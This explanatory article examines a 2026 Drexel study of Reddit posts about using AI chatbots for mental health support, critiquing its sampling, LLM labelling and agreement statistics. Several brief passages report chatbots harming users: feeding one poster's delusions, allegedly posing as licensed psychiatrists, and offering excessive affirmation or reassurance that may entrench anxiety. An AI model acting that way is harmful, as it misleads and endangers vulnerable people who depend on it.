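# The 2026 Drexel study of Reddit posts on AI chatbots and therapy

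## The study and the two theories behind it

On 27 May 2026 Drexel University, in Philadelphia, announced a study of how people on Reddit write about using AI chatbots for emotional support or therapy. The study draws on 5,126 posts from 47 mental health boards (subreddits) on Reddit, a public discussion site where most people post under pseudonyms. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can converse on any subject.

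According to the announcement, *Drexel Study Reveals How People Use AI for Mental Health Support*, most users who wrote such posts see the chatbots as "supplements to — not substitutes for" human therapy, and many worry about becoming addicted to the programs or emotionally dependent on them. The researchers counted posts, however, so whether their counts support these claims about users needs checking.

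Elham Aghakhani, a doctoral student at Drexel and the lead author, wrote the study with Rezvaneh (Shadi) Rezapour, an assistant professor of computer and information science there who led the research. Rezapour's lab studies the stories people tell online. She said they did the study because people are turning to general-purpose chatbots that weren't designed or clinically validated for mental health support, and it would help to know how people use them and where they see value and risk.

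The paper, *Like a Therapist, But Not*, has three research questions. In plain terms:

- What do people say they use AI for, how do they feel about it, and how do they rate it against human therapy?
- Which beliefs about the technology (that it is useful, say, or trustworthy) go with a favourable attitude to using it?
- Does anything like the working relationship between a client and a therapist appear in the posts, and does it go with good or bad experiences?

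The researchers state that they did not evaluate mental health outcomes, therapeutic efficacy or clinical safety.

They posted the paper as a preprint on 28 January 2026. Aghakhani and Rezapour's dataset, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support on Reddit* (2026), followed on 24 February. It contains post identifiers and labels but not the posts' text. The paper then went to the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. ServiceNow AI Research's *Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), 2026* lists 4 April as the date for final decisions, and Aghakhani had reported the paper's acceptance by the end of that month. The press release came in May and linked to the January preprint. The conference ran from 2 to 7 July in San Diego, according to ACL's *Main Conference* page.

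### Scripted, general-purpose and companion chatbots

Mental health chatbots existed before ChatGPT, but the earlier ones worked quite differently. The standard example is Woebot, made by a company that the clinical psychologist Alison Darcy founded in 2017. Harvard's *Woebot* describes how the chatbot's text conversations followed established talking therapies, chiefly cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice unhelpful thoughts and test them against the facts. Staff wrote Woebot's lines in advance, and the software chose among them based on what the user typed. This made Woebot limited and sometimes repetitive, but a clinician could read every line before any user received it.

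HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reported that the company would retire the Woebot app on 30 June 2025. Four years earlier, US regulators had given the company's program for postpartum depression "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but is not an approval. Programs made for mental health are also no longer necessarily scripted. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues describe a randomized trial they ran at Woebot Health of a program that generates its replies.

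A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT generates a new reply each time, so no clinician can read its replies beforehand. Its makers did not design it for mental health care or test it clinically for that use. The law firm Steptoe notes in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* that the most common mental health use of AI involves products that the US Food and Drug Administration has never reviewed for that purpose.

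Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, also generate their replies, but their makers built them for ongoing personal conversation or roleplay. Steptoe notes that the Federal Trade Commission has issued compulsory orders to seven companies whose chatbots act as companions, and that Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that its bots had posed as licensed psychiatrists.

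These categories describe products, but people also use the products for purposes outside their category. Data & Society's *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* describes people using both ChatGPT and Replika in ways that look a lot like therapy, such as asking for advice, sharing secrets and seeking comfort. Someone can use ChatGPT for company every evening, or ask a Replika character to help plan the week. In the Drexel study, "companionship" therefore refers to a purpose the poster described, whether or not they were using a companion product.

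People have practical reasons to turn to a chatbot. Therapy is often expensive, may involve a wait of weeks or months, and requires telling another person things one may be ashamed of. A chatbot is free or cheap and available at any hour. An earlier analysis of Reddit posts, which Santa Clara University's *Can AI Really Care?* summarizes, found that people liked ChatGPT's constant availability, emotional support, constructive feedback and what they took to be its objectivity. They used it to work through difficult emotions, re-enact distressing events and disclose secrets, and some used it to supplement therapy they already had.

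The number of people who use LLMs for mental health purposes is less clear than Drexel University's announcement makes it look. The announcement cites a 2025 American Psychological Association survey as suggesting that almost half of US adults aged 18 to 80 had done so in the past year. Sentio, a California training program for therapists, reports nearly the same share among people who have a mental health condition and already use LLMs, a much narrower group. Half is believable for that group but would be startling for all adults. The figure Drexel cites may also have originally applied to a narrower group, though the similarity between the numbers is only a hint of this.

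### Supplement and substitute

People's reasons for turning to a chatbot are relevant to the claim about supplements, because some apply to people who have a therapist and others to people who cannot get one. A chatbot is a supplement when a person uses it in addition to a human therapist, for instance to prepare for a session or practise an exercise the therapist set. It is a substitute when a person uses it instead of a therapist, either because they prefer the chatbot or because they would rather see a therapist but can't find or afford one.

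The second half of that definition can cause confusion. In Drexel University's announcement, Rezapour said that few people were using AI as a replacement for therapy. She said posters more commonly wrote about combining it with therapy or turning to it when human care was "unavailable, inaccessible or insufficient". The first use supplements therapy, but turning to AI because care is inaccessible may well be substituting, even if the person doesn't think the chatbot compares well with a therapist. The study labels posts "complementary" when they present AI as adding to human therapy, rather than as better or worse than it. This label describes how the poster compared the two, not whether the poster had a therapist at the time.

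### The Technology Acceptance Model

The researchers used two theories to sort what people wrote. Drexel University calls both "sociological", which is slightly inaccurate because one comes from research on office computing and the other from psychotherapy.

The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) is meant to explain why people use some computer systems and not others. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) proposed that this depends mainly on two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how far a person believes that a system would improve their performance at work. Perceived ease of use is how far they believe that using it would take no effort. Under this theory, people will not use a useful program if they don't believe it is useful.

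Davis's main contribution was a way to measure the two. He wrote questionnaire items for each, tried them on 152 users of four programs in two studies, and cut them down to six items per belief. The answers hung together very well, with reliabilities of 0.98 for usefulness and 0.94 for ease of use, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. He then compared them with usage:

| Belief | Correlation with current use (first study) | Correlation with predicted future use (second study) |
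|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Perceived ease of use | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Usefulness was the better predictor both times. Davis's further analysis suggested that ease of use might matter mainly because people find an easy program more useful, and not as a separate cause. Throughout the table, "use" means what people said about their present or future use. Because self-reported use is not the same as actual use, a later test, *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, measured how much people actually used an electronic mail system.

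Venkatesh and Davis (2000) extended the model in *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model* to explain why people believe a system is useful. They included social influences, such as whether people who matter to the user think he or she should use the system, and factors related to the work itself, such as output quality (how well the system does the job) and result demonstrability (whether the user can point to what it achieved). They followed 156 people at four organizations, two where use was voluntary and two where it was compulsory, and questioned them before a new system arrived, one month after, and three months after. The results supported the extended model at all four. Other researchers, particularly in health care, have since added trust and perceived risk.

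The Drexel study uses seven of these dimensions. Suppose a woman with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder asks ChatGPT to break her Saturday chores into small steps. Perceived usefulness is whether she thinks it helps her get through the day, and ease of use is whether she finds it easy to type the request. Output quality is whether the plan is sensible, and result demonstrability is whether she can connect her clean kitchen to the plan. Trust is her confidence in what ChatGPT tells her, while perceived risk includes any worry about what happens to her data. Social influence plays a part if she tried it because her sister recommended it.

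### The therapeutic alliance

Therapists have long suspected that the relationship with the client matters as much as the technique. In *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance*, Bordin (1979) adapted that idea from psychoanalysis to fit any kind of therapy. In his account, an alliance consists of agreement on goals, a set of tasks, and a bond.

A man who dreads making phone calls might agree with his therapist on the goal of ringing his bank or his landlord without putting it off for a week. The task is what they do to reach that goal: before each call he writes down what he fears will happen, and afterwards he compares it with what did happen. The bond is the trust that lets him admit, the following week, that he hung up twice and lied about it to his wife. Without that trust he might hide the failure. But even a warm bond would not get him to make the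 calls if there were no task.

Bordin thought that the parts of the alliance depend on one another. He argued that a task works better when the therapist can connect it vividly to the patient's own sense of what is wrong. He also thought that different kinds of work build different kinds of bonds. Giving a patient a form for recording his assertive and submissive acts each day builds one kind, and a therapist's sharing her own feelings builds another, which is not necessarily stronger. Bordin proposed that the strength of the alliance explains much, perhaps all, of a therapy's success, whatever the method. He admitted that there was little direct evidence for this in 1979, and that what there was came from therapists who leaned toward psychoanalysis.

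Horvath and Marx, writing on Bordin's concept of the alliance, say that client and counsellor must both see the tasks as relevant and effective, accept responsibility for carrying them out, and endorse and value the goals. Researchers usually measure the alliance with questionnaires for the client, the therapist or an observer of their sessions.

### From questionnaires to Reddit posts

Bordin expected the alliance to apply outside therapy, which makes it more plausible to extend the idea to software. He thought it would fit anyone who seeks change together with someone who helps bring it about, such as students and teachers, community groups and their leaders, or even children and parents. If the man with the phone problem gets his exercise from ChatGPT, there is still a goal and a task, and he may feel something like a bond.

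With a chatbot, the other party's half of the agreement is missing. An LLM will readily produce words of agreement with a great many goals, including poor ones, so its agreement carries little information. A therapist might refuse to work towards the man's goal of having his wife make the calls. When the study finds "goal alignment" in a post, it has found that the user felt the chatbot served his purpose, which is useful to know but closer to satisfaction than to Bordin's mutual agreement. Bordin's theory is also mainly about people who want something to change. A person who talks to a chatbot for company on long evenings may not want to change anything, so it is hard to say what task or goal alignment would mean for her.

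The Technology Acceptance Model is hard to apply to Reddit posts for different reasons. Davis asked every user the same questions, so a low usefulness score meant that the person thought the program was not useful. Reddit users weren't answering set questions, so a writer who doesn't mention trust may trust the chatbot completely, not trust it at all, or never have considered the matter. Davis's users also rated the programs themselves, while in the Drexel study a reader, usually an LLM, infers the belief from the writer's words. A post captures only one moment, whereas Venkatesh and Davis went back to the same people over several months. Few of the posts state whether the writer intends to keep using AI, which is what the model is supposed to predict, so the researchers used positive or negative feeling as a substitute.

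The researchers call the two theories "interpretive lenses" for reading the posts and say that their findings neither validate nor refute either one. That seems the right way to treat them. The theories are useful as a list of things to look for, because the researchers use them to check whether each post mentions results, trust or a bond. A looser reading might record only whether the writer liked the chatbot. However, the theories' terms still carry associations from the fields they came from. "Therapeutic alliance" suggests treatment that works, because in psychotherapy a strong alliance tends to go with improvement. Nobody has shown that a Reddit user's sense of shared understanding with ChatGPT also tends to go with improvement.

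"Usefulness" is also ambiguous. A program that office workers find useful probably does help them with their work, but people with anxiety can find a chatbot useful without benefiting from it. A man who asks a chatbot twenty times a night whether his headache is a tumour may find every answer useful because each one calms him for ten minutes. The Technology Acceptance Model would correctly predict that he keeps using the chatbot, even though the repeated asking may be what keeps his fear going.

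## How the 5,126 posts were selected

The researchers first had to find posts about AI on boards where people mostly write about other things. They began with 4.7 million posts and kept about 0.1%. Each cut affected whose experiences the later percentages describe.

### The 47 boards

The researchers chose boards to cover the categories of DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. Of the 47 boards, 37 each belong to one of 14 diagnostic categories. Anxiety disorders have five boards, including r/Anxiety and r/socialanxiety, while obsessive-compulsive disorder has only r/OCD. The other ten are more general or fit no single diagnosis. They include r/mentalhealth, r/SuicideWatch, r/therapy, r/selfimprovement, r/therapists and r/Antipsychiatry.

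Choosing boards this way brings in people whom a survey of the general public would barely reach. For example, r/DID, the board for dissociative identity disorder, supplied 35,054 posts to the pool that the researchers searched. The pool covers a wide range of categories but isn't balanced, because the boards differ enormously in size. Seven boards (r/SuicideWatch, r/BPD, r/depression, r/mentalhealth, r/ADHD, r/autism and r/Anxiety) supplied 51% of the posts.

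Boards with more subscribers did not always supply more posts. r/HealthAnxiety has 135,000 subscribers but supplied only 873 posts, whereas r/PanicAttack has 40,000 and supplied 15,668. The small number from r/HealthAnxiety could limit what the study can show about reassurance seeking, because that board is an obvious place for people who keep asking a chatbot about a headache to post, though they might use r/Anxiety instead.

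The choice of boards also affects what the study can show about diagnoses. When a writer named no condition, the researchers used the board as a stand-in where they could, so a post on r/Anxiety counted as anxiety-related. Martinsone, Martinsone and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies in *Artificial Intelligence in Reddit Mental Health Discourse* and found that the 15 using AI to analyse mental health posts on Reddit frequently relied on such proxy labels, with little attention to whether the labels measured what they were supposed to. The shortcut looks especially weak on r/dementia, since a person who asks ChatGPT how to calm a confused parent doesn't have dementia.

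### From 4.7 million posts to 5,126

Aghakhani and Rezapour describe the selection as a combination of keyword search, checking by an LLM and human review. The numbers fell as follows:

| Stage | Posts remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected from the 47 boards | 4,703,056 | – |
| After cleaning | 3,530,486 | 75.1% |
| Containing at least one AI keyword | 572,734 | 16.2% |
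| Judged relevant by GPT-4o mini | 6,206 | 1.1% |
| Final sample | 5,126 | 82.6% |

The posts date from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 15 August 2025. Cleaning removed almost 1.2 million of them. Collections of Reddit posts usually include many that can't be analysed because the writer or a moderator has removed the text. In any study of this kind, if a board's moderators delete posts about ChatGPT, its members will seem never to mention it.

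An outside figure suggests the collection was reasonably complete for r/OCD. Sun, Pittenger and Ching, in *Analyzing the Contents of a Large, Public Online Peer Support Forum*, put its traffic at 100 to 200 new posts a day. The Drexel researchers had 143,210 posts from the board after cleaning, or about 145 a day over the 33 months.

To build their keyword list, the researchers sampled 120,000 posts, drew about 800 AI-related terms from them and cut these to 146. Starting from real posts was a good idea, because people on these boards may use nicknames and misspellings that a researcher wouldn't think of. The sample could still have missed rare terms. If it was random, a product mentioned in one post in 100,000 had about a 30% chance of not appearing in it. Missing such a product would have little effect, though, since only about 35 of the 3.5 million posts would mention it.

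A more serious gap is that some people write about a chatbot without using any of the 146 terms. No keyword list would catch a post whose writer says only that she has been "talking to it every night" and leaves readers to work out the rest from her previous posts.

The list was evidently broad. It matched about one in six posts on boards about depression, drinking and sleep apnoea, and it is hard to believe that so many were about AI. Presumably many of the terms also have ordinary meanings. A broad list makes sense when a later step filters the matches, because that step can remove false matches with little extra computing time but can't recover posts the list missed.

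GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in 2024, classified 6,206 of the 572,734 matching posts as relevant, or about one in 92. This was by far the most severe cut in the process. The final step removed another 1,080 posts, more than a sixth of those remaining, which left 5,126 in the sample.

The researchers divided the remaining 5,126 posts into two groups, experiential and exploratory. In the 3,605 experiential posts (70%), people describe using AI for emotional support or therapy. In the other 1,521 (30%), they are considering the idea or asking about it. "ChatGPT got me through last night's panic attack" would be experiential, and "Has anyone tried ChatGPT for panic attacks?" would be exploratory.

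Human readers also checked the work, and the researchers report two figures for how well the readers agreed, 0.90 and 0.78. Both are values of Fleiss' kappa, which compares the agreement among several readers with what they would reach by guessing:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the readers chose between two labels and used each one half the time, any two of them would agree on 50% of posts by chance. A kappa of 0.90 would then correspond to agreement on 95% of posts, and 0.78 to agreement on 89%.

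Both values are high, which suggests that people can apply the researchers' definitions consistently. But they only measure agreement on the posts people read, not how many relevant posts the selection missed. Some could be among the half a million that GPT-4o mini rejected.

### How many relevant posts the model could have missed

The model rejected about 566,500 posts that contained a keyword. If it was wrong about 1% of them, it discarded about 5,700 relevant posts, and the final sample of 5,126 contains less than half of the relevant total. If it was wrong about 0.1%, it discarded about 570, or a tenth of the total. These rates are illustrations, not estimates of the model's actual error rate, but they show that even a small error rate could exclude a large share of the relevant posts.

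Checking for errors this rare takes a lot of reading. Someone who reads 300 randomly chosen rejected posts and finds no mistakes can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1% (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is roughly 0.05), so thousands of posts could still be missing. To lower that limit to 0.1%, she would have to read about 3,000 posts without finding a mistake.

The error rate is plausibly well below 1%. If most of the keyword matches had nothing to do with AI, most of the rejections were easy, and even a small model would rarely get them wrong. The difficult cases are posts in which someone mentions a chatbot in passing.

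Aghakhani and Rezapour kept only posts "meaningfully discussing" the use of AI in mental health contexts. Posts that mention AI only in passing probably differ from the ones they kept, so leaving them out could distort the results. For example, a woman might write a long post about her divorce and say in one line that she went over a letter to her ex-husband with ChatGPT before showing it to her therapist. She is using AI as a supplement, but a strict reader would leave her post out because it is about the divorce. A man who writes 800 words about being unable to stop talking to a chatbot would certainly be included.

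The rule is reasonable, since one line about ChatGPT gives a reader very little to label. But it favours people who treat AI as a topic in itself, either because it helped them a great deal or because it frightened them. That would tend to raise the share of posts that report worries such as dependence. The effect on the claim about chatbots supplementing therapy is harder to guess, because the rule could also leave out people who have replaced a therapist with a chatbot and see nothing remarkable in it.

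### Posts and people

The study's findings about therapy, dependence and trust come from 5,126 Reddit posts, which the researchers selected from the millions they searched. Drexel University's announcement describes the study as "drawing on millions of Reddit posts", which refers to the number searched. Counting posts can also give very different results from counting users.

If 90 contented people each post once about chatbots, and 10 worried people each post nine times because they keep coming back for advice, half of the 180 posts express worry, although only a tenth of the people are worried. Such an imbalance could easily arise on a support board, where people in difficulty have more reason to return. The same person may also post the same text on both r/Anxiety and r/OCD, or praise ChatGPT in March and regret it in June.

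A researcher with access to Reddit could check how far this affected the Drexel sample by using the post identifiers in the dataset to look up and count the accounts behind the posts that are still online. The number of accounts could still be higher than the number of people, because some people use a separate account for things they want to keep apart from their other posts.

The sample also leaves out comments, the replies people write under a post. For example, if someone on r/TalkTherapy asks whether anybody uses ChatGPT between sessions, the question can enter the sample as an exploratory post, even though the person asking may never have used AI for support. If 40 people reply explaining how they use it, the sample includes none of those replies.

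Exploratory posts make up almost a third of the sample, enough to affect the headline figures. According to the announcement, 51% of posts (2,637) mention risks or limitations. The share of experiential posts that mention a risk could be anywhere from 31%, if every exploratory post mentions one, to 73%, if none do, though neither extreme is likely. The 51% figure therefore includes posts by some people who have only thought about using AI for their mental health.

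Other writers are professionals, including those on r/therapists, a board for clinicians that supplied 61,887 posts to the pool. Creswell Baez, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used a Reddit forum for therapists to study their views on AI in *Understanding Therapists Perspectives on Generative AI in Mental Health Contexts*. A therapist who asks whether it is safe to let software transcribe her sessions is not turning to a chatbot for comfort, but the Drexel study has a category called "clinical support" that covers documentation and transcription, and her worry about confidentiality would count among the privacy risks.

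Therapists also have a professional stake in how AI compares with therapy. A therapist who writes that a chatbot is worse than a human therapist may well be right, but she isn't speaking as a client who has tried both. Members of r/Antipsychiatry, a board for critics of psychiatry, may be inclined to favor AI. Combining these groups is fine for a study of how people on Reddit talk about AI, but a claim about what "users" think should be based on clients' posts alone.

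### What Reddit can and cannot show

Martinsone and colleagues attribute Reddit's value for mental health research to its large, anonymous boards on specific topics. Posters wrote unprompted about whatever mattered to them, including things a researcher might not have thought to ask about. A pseudonym also makes it easier to admit to something embarrassing that people might not tell an interviewer, such as an erotic roleplay with a chatbot that they now feel guilty about.

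Only two of the reviewers' 18 studies dealt with how Reddit users experience conversational AI, although the reviewers searched a single database and may have missed others. In both studies, some users liked how accessible and non-judgmental the chatbots were, but users also worried about bad advice, excessive affirmation and privacy.

Reddit users post under pseudonyms, which helps them to be frank but makes what they say impossible to verify. A reader can't tell whether the writer has OCD, has a therapist or has used the chatbot at all. Nor can a reader distinguish a satisfied customer of a wellness app from a developer praising his own product.

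Most members of these boards also don't post. Sun and colleagues counted more than 180,000 users on r/OCD at the time of their study. Even if a different person wrote each of the 200 posts on a busy day, only about one member in 900 would have posted that day. The Drexel researchers acknowledge that people who write publicly about AI and mental health are a self-selected group, and that the sample may over-represent polarized or especially reflective experiences. Only a survey of a representative sample could show how common those experiences are among users in general.

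The sample may miss some heavy chatbot users because they now post less on Reddit. For example, someone who used to write on r/depression at two in the morning might now talk to ChatGPT instead, and the more it replaces the forum for her, the less likely she is to post there about it. Researchers can't count these people from Reddit posts, but they would be among the clearest cases of AI replacing human support, even if that support came from other forum members rather than a therapist.

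None of the 47 boards is devoted to a chatbot, although Reddit has boards for users of Replika and Character.AI, and one called r/ChatbotAddiction. The Drexel sample includes companion users only if they brought the subject to a mental health board, as did one writer who describes how Character.AI fed their delusions during psychotic episodes. The sample therefore probably misses many contented companion users, who have no reason to visit such a board, along with people who took their trouble with a chatbot to a board made for it. The first omission makes dependence look more common and the second makes it look less common, and the selection counts don't show which effect is larger.

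The researchers point out that users of each board also share habits of speech. Someone who has learned on r/OCD that reassurance feeds compulsions may describe asking ChatGPT the same question ten times as a relapse, while someone on r/selfimprovement might describe much the same behaviour as journalling. Part of the difference between their posts would then come from the boards and not from anything the chatbot did.

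The researchers included only posts in English, which leaves out people who talk to chatbots in other languages and may have quite different health systems. Whether people use AI to supplement or replace a therapist depends a good deal on whether a therapist is available, so the pattern may not hold for those people.

The sample also combines posts from 33 months, although the products changed a great deal in that time. One writer complains that a Bing AI they talked to when anxious said it didn't want to be friends. Microsoft dropped the name Bing Chat in late 2023, but a complaint like that counts the same as one from the summer of 2025 about a much more capable system. The latest posts predate every model released in 2026.

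## How the posts were labelled and how accurate the labels are

The researchers used LLMs to label the 5,126 posts. Two authors also labelled 100 of the posts themselves, to check the models' labels against their own.

### The questions and the permitted answers

For each post, the model received the text, the name of the board, a list of questions and a short definition of each. For most questions it had to choose from fixed answers. The researchers tested the models on 13 of these:

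| Label | Permitted answers besides "not mentioned" | Posts with "not mentioned" |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | useful, not useful | 29% |
| Ease of use | easy, difficult | 87% |
| Perceived trust | trustworthy, untrustworthy | 83% |
| Output quality | good, poor | 53% |
| Result demonstrability | positive results, negative results | 50% |
| Intention to continue | yes, no | 83% |
| Social influence | present ("absent" replaces "not mentioned") | 87% |
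| Perceived risks | mentioned | 48% |
| Sentiment | positive, neutral, negative | – |
| Bond | strong, weak | 79% |
| Task | aligned, misaligned | 38% |
| Goal | aligned, misaligned | 48% |
| Comparison to therapy | better, worse, complementary | 75% or 84% |

The last row has two figures because the paper's table of label shares gives 84%, while the post counts in its text imply 75%.

The "not mentioned" label means the model doesn't have to assign a writer an opinion on something they never brought up. It also means percentages can vary greatly depending on which posts are counted. For example, 11% of all posts describe AI as untrustworthy, which is 61% of the posts that mention trust.

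The model also wrote short phrases of its own describing, for example, what the writer used AI for and which risks they mentioned. The researchers then used an LLM to help group these phrases into categories such as "companionship" and "addiction and dependence". The published accuracy scores cover only the 13 questions in the table. They show how well a model can tell whether a post mentions a risk, but not how well it can tell dependence from other risks.

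In one of the paper's sample posts, "Free Counselling", the writer tells people who have no money for therapy that ChatGPT has helped a lot, has good resources and is trained to be compassionate. The model labelled ChatGPT useful, easy to use and trustworthy, with good output and positive results. It labelled the sentiment positive, the task and goal aligned and the bond strong, and it recorded that the writer intended to keep using ChatGPT.

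Some of these labels follow directly from the text, but others need more inference. In the abridged version that the paper prints, the writer expresses no attachment to ChatGPT and no plan to keep using it. The full post may contain both, or the model may have inferred them because everything else in the post was so favourable.

The labels don't record whether the writer of a post had a therapist, although Drexel University's claim about chatbots as supplements to therapy depends on that. The closest label is the comparison to therapy, which was defined for the model only as "Comparison with traditional therapy". The prompt did not explain when a post should count as complementary.

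### How far two readers agreed

The two authors gave the same answer for 74% to 95% of the 100 posts, depending on the question. Adjusted for chance, their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.60 on Cohen's kappa and from 0.64 to 0.94 on Gwet's AC1.

The researchers described the agreement as "substantial to near-perfect". This kind of wording comes from Landis and Koch's 1977 scale for kappa, on which 0.37 is "fair" and 0.60 is "moderate". The phrase fits the AC1 values much better. *AnyGroundBench* (2026) also uses it for AC1 values between 0.78 and 0.95.

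Both measures use the formula given earlier for Fleiss' kappa but calculate chance agreement differently, which greatly affects the result when one answer is far more common than the others.

Suppose two readers check 100 posts for social influence. They both answer "absent" for 88 posts and "present" for 4. They disagree on the other 8, and each answers "present" for 4 of those. They agree on 92% of posts, and each answers "present" for 8 posts in total.

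| Measure | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853 | 0.46 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.147 | 0.91 |

Kappa's chance agreement is how often the readers would agree if they assigned labels at their usual rates without reading the posts. Two readers who answer "absent" 92% of the time would agree on 85% of posts that way, so agreeing on 92% is not much of an improvement. In Gwet's formula, by contrast, chance agreement is highest when the readers use the answers equally often and low when one answer dominates.

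Kappa can be absurdly low when nearly all the scores are identical. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 items but had a kappa of 0.00 for this reason. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that AC1 tends to be more stable when some labels are much more common than others, and that some researchers report it alongside kappa, as the Drexel team did.

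That doesn't make AC1 a corrected version of kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites the objection that switching between them changes the underlying model of chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) also quotes some statisticians who defend kappa's low values on the grounds that high reliability is very hard to achieve for any measure when the subjects are nearly all alike.

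This defence seems right for the Drexel labels. In the example, each reader answered "present" for 8 posts, and the other reader agreed on only 4 of them. Measuring how often social influence occurs depends on labelling those posts correctly, but an AC1 of 0.91 mostly reflects agreement about posts without social influence.

### How the five models compared

The researchers scored five models against the human labels, using precision, recall and F1. Suppose people label 10 posts complementary and a model labels 12, of which 7 are the same posts. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are right, 7 out of 12 or 0.58. Recall is the share of the human-labelled posts that the model found, 7 out of 10 or 0.70. F1 combines them:

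F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.64

Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each permitted answer, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. A macro F1 of 0.64 therefore doesn't mean that 64% of posts have the right label. The share could be much higher if the model is accurate on "not mentioned" and less accurate on the other answers.

Averaged over the 13 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 0.70, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 0.68, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 0.67, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 0.60 and Alibaba's Qwen3 0.59. The first three were close overall but had different strengths:

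| Label | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Ease of use | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Perceived trust | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Output quality | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Result demonstrability | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Intention to continue | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Social influence | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Perceived risks | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
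| Bond | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Task | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Goal | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Comparison to therapy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Sentiment | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The researchers therefore used GPT-5.2 to label usefulness, trust, results and the other judgements of the technology, and Gemini 3 Pro to label social influence, perceived risks and the three parts of the therapeutic alliance. The best scores on each question average 0.75, which is higher than any single model's average.

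The labels' real accuracy is probably a little lower than the scores suggest, because the researchers used the same 100 posts to score the models and to choose the best ones. Some margins were tiny. GPT-5.2 led by 0.01 on trust, and Gemini 3 Pro only tied with Claude Opus 4.5 on goal. Some of the leads would probably disappear on another 100 posts.

The two weakest labels are goal and comparison to therapy, on which no model scored above 0.64. The claim about supplements depends on the comparison label. If the F1 for "not mentioned" was 0.92, which would be unsurprising for such a common answer, then "better", "worse" and "complementary" averaged about 0.55.

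These scores are also very uncertain, because 100 posts contain few examples of the rare answers. Only 1.3% of all posts describe AI as difficult to use, so a typical sample of 100 has one. A model that misses that post gets an F1 of zero for "difficult", and its macro F1 for ease of use can't exceed 0.67. This may partly explain why scores on that question range from 0.27 to 0.76. The answer "better" than therapy is also rare, at about three posts in 100.

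### What label errors do to totals

An F1 score doesn't show whether a model finds a label too often or too rarely. For that one needs its sensitivity (another name for recall) and its false-positive rate, which is the share of posts without the label that it labels anyway. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how they affect a total:

measured share = sensitivity × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

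The model labelled 478 posts, or 9.3%, as complementary. If it finds 70% of the posts that deserve the label, the true share is 6.6% with a false-positive rate of 5%, and 10.7% with a rate of 2%. Among the 90 or so hand-labelled posts that aren't complementary, those two rates differ by only about three false positives, so a check of this size can't distinguish them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise found that false positives cause most of the error when the content being counted is rare.

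The headline figure on risks is more reliable. Gemini 3 Pro's recall, averaged over "mentioned" and "not mentioned", was 0.88. If its rates of false alarms and misses were equal, the measured 51% corresponds to a true share of 52%. In the unlikely event that all its mistakes were false alarms, the true share would be 36%, and if they were all misses, it would be 68%. "About half" is therefore a fair description, but the labels can't establish the "over half" stated in the paper's discussion.

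### What label errors do to comparisons

Many of the study's findings compare groups of posts, such as those about companionship and those about planning. Labelling errors tend to make real differences between groups look smaller if they are equally common in every group, but they can create or reverse a difference if they are more common in some groups.

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, a study of 1.25 million news comments, Yue and Vance (2026) found that Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer model than any in the Drexel study, wrongly flagged 12% of non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater wrongly flagged 6% and 10%. People say "you" more often deeper in a thread, so toxicity appeared to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply when Haiku labelled the comments. It fell slightly according to the human labels.

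A high kappa wouldn't have revealed this problem, because Yue and Vance proved that a model with a kappa of 0.9 against the human labels could still produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65.

The Drexel prompt could cause the same kind of error because it includes the name of the board. A model may be more likely to label someone's repeated questions to ChatGPT as a risk if the board is given as r/OCD than if the same post is listed under r/selfimprovement. Some of the differences between conditions would then come from the prompt. The researchers could test this by removing the board's name from a few hundred posts and labelling them again.

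*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes how errors in different labels can also be correlated because the labels come from the same text. If a cheerful tone makes a model more likely to label a post both "positive" and "useful", positivity and usefulness will look more strongly associated than they are.

Using GPT-5.2 to judge how useful and trustworthy writers found AI may also have introduced bias, because its maker, OpenAI, also makes ChatGPT, which many of the posts are about. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.2 favours ChatGPT, but a slight tendency to do so wouldn't show up in 100 posts.

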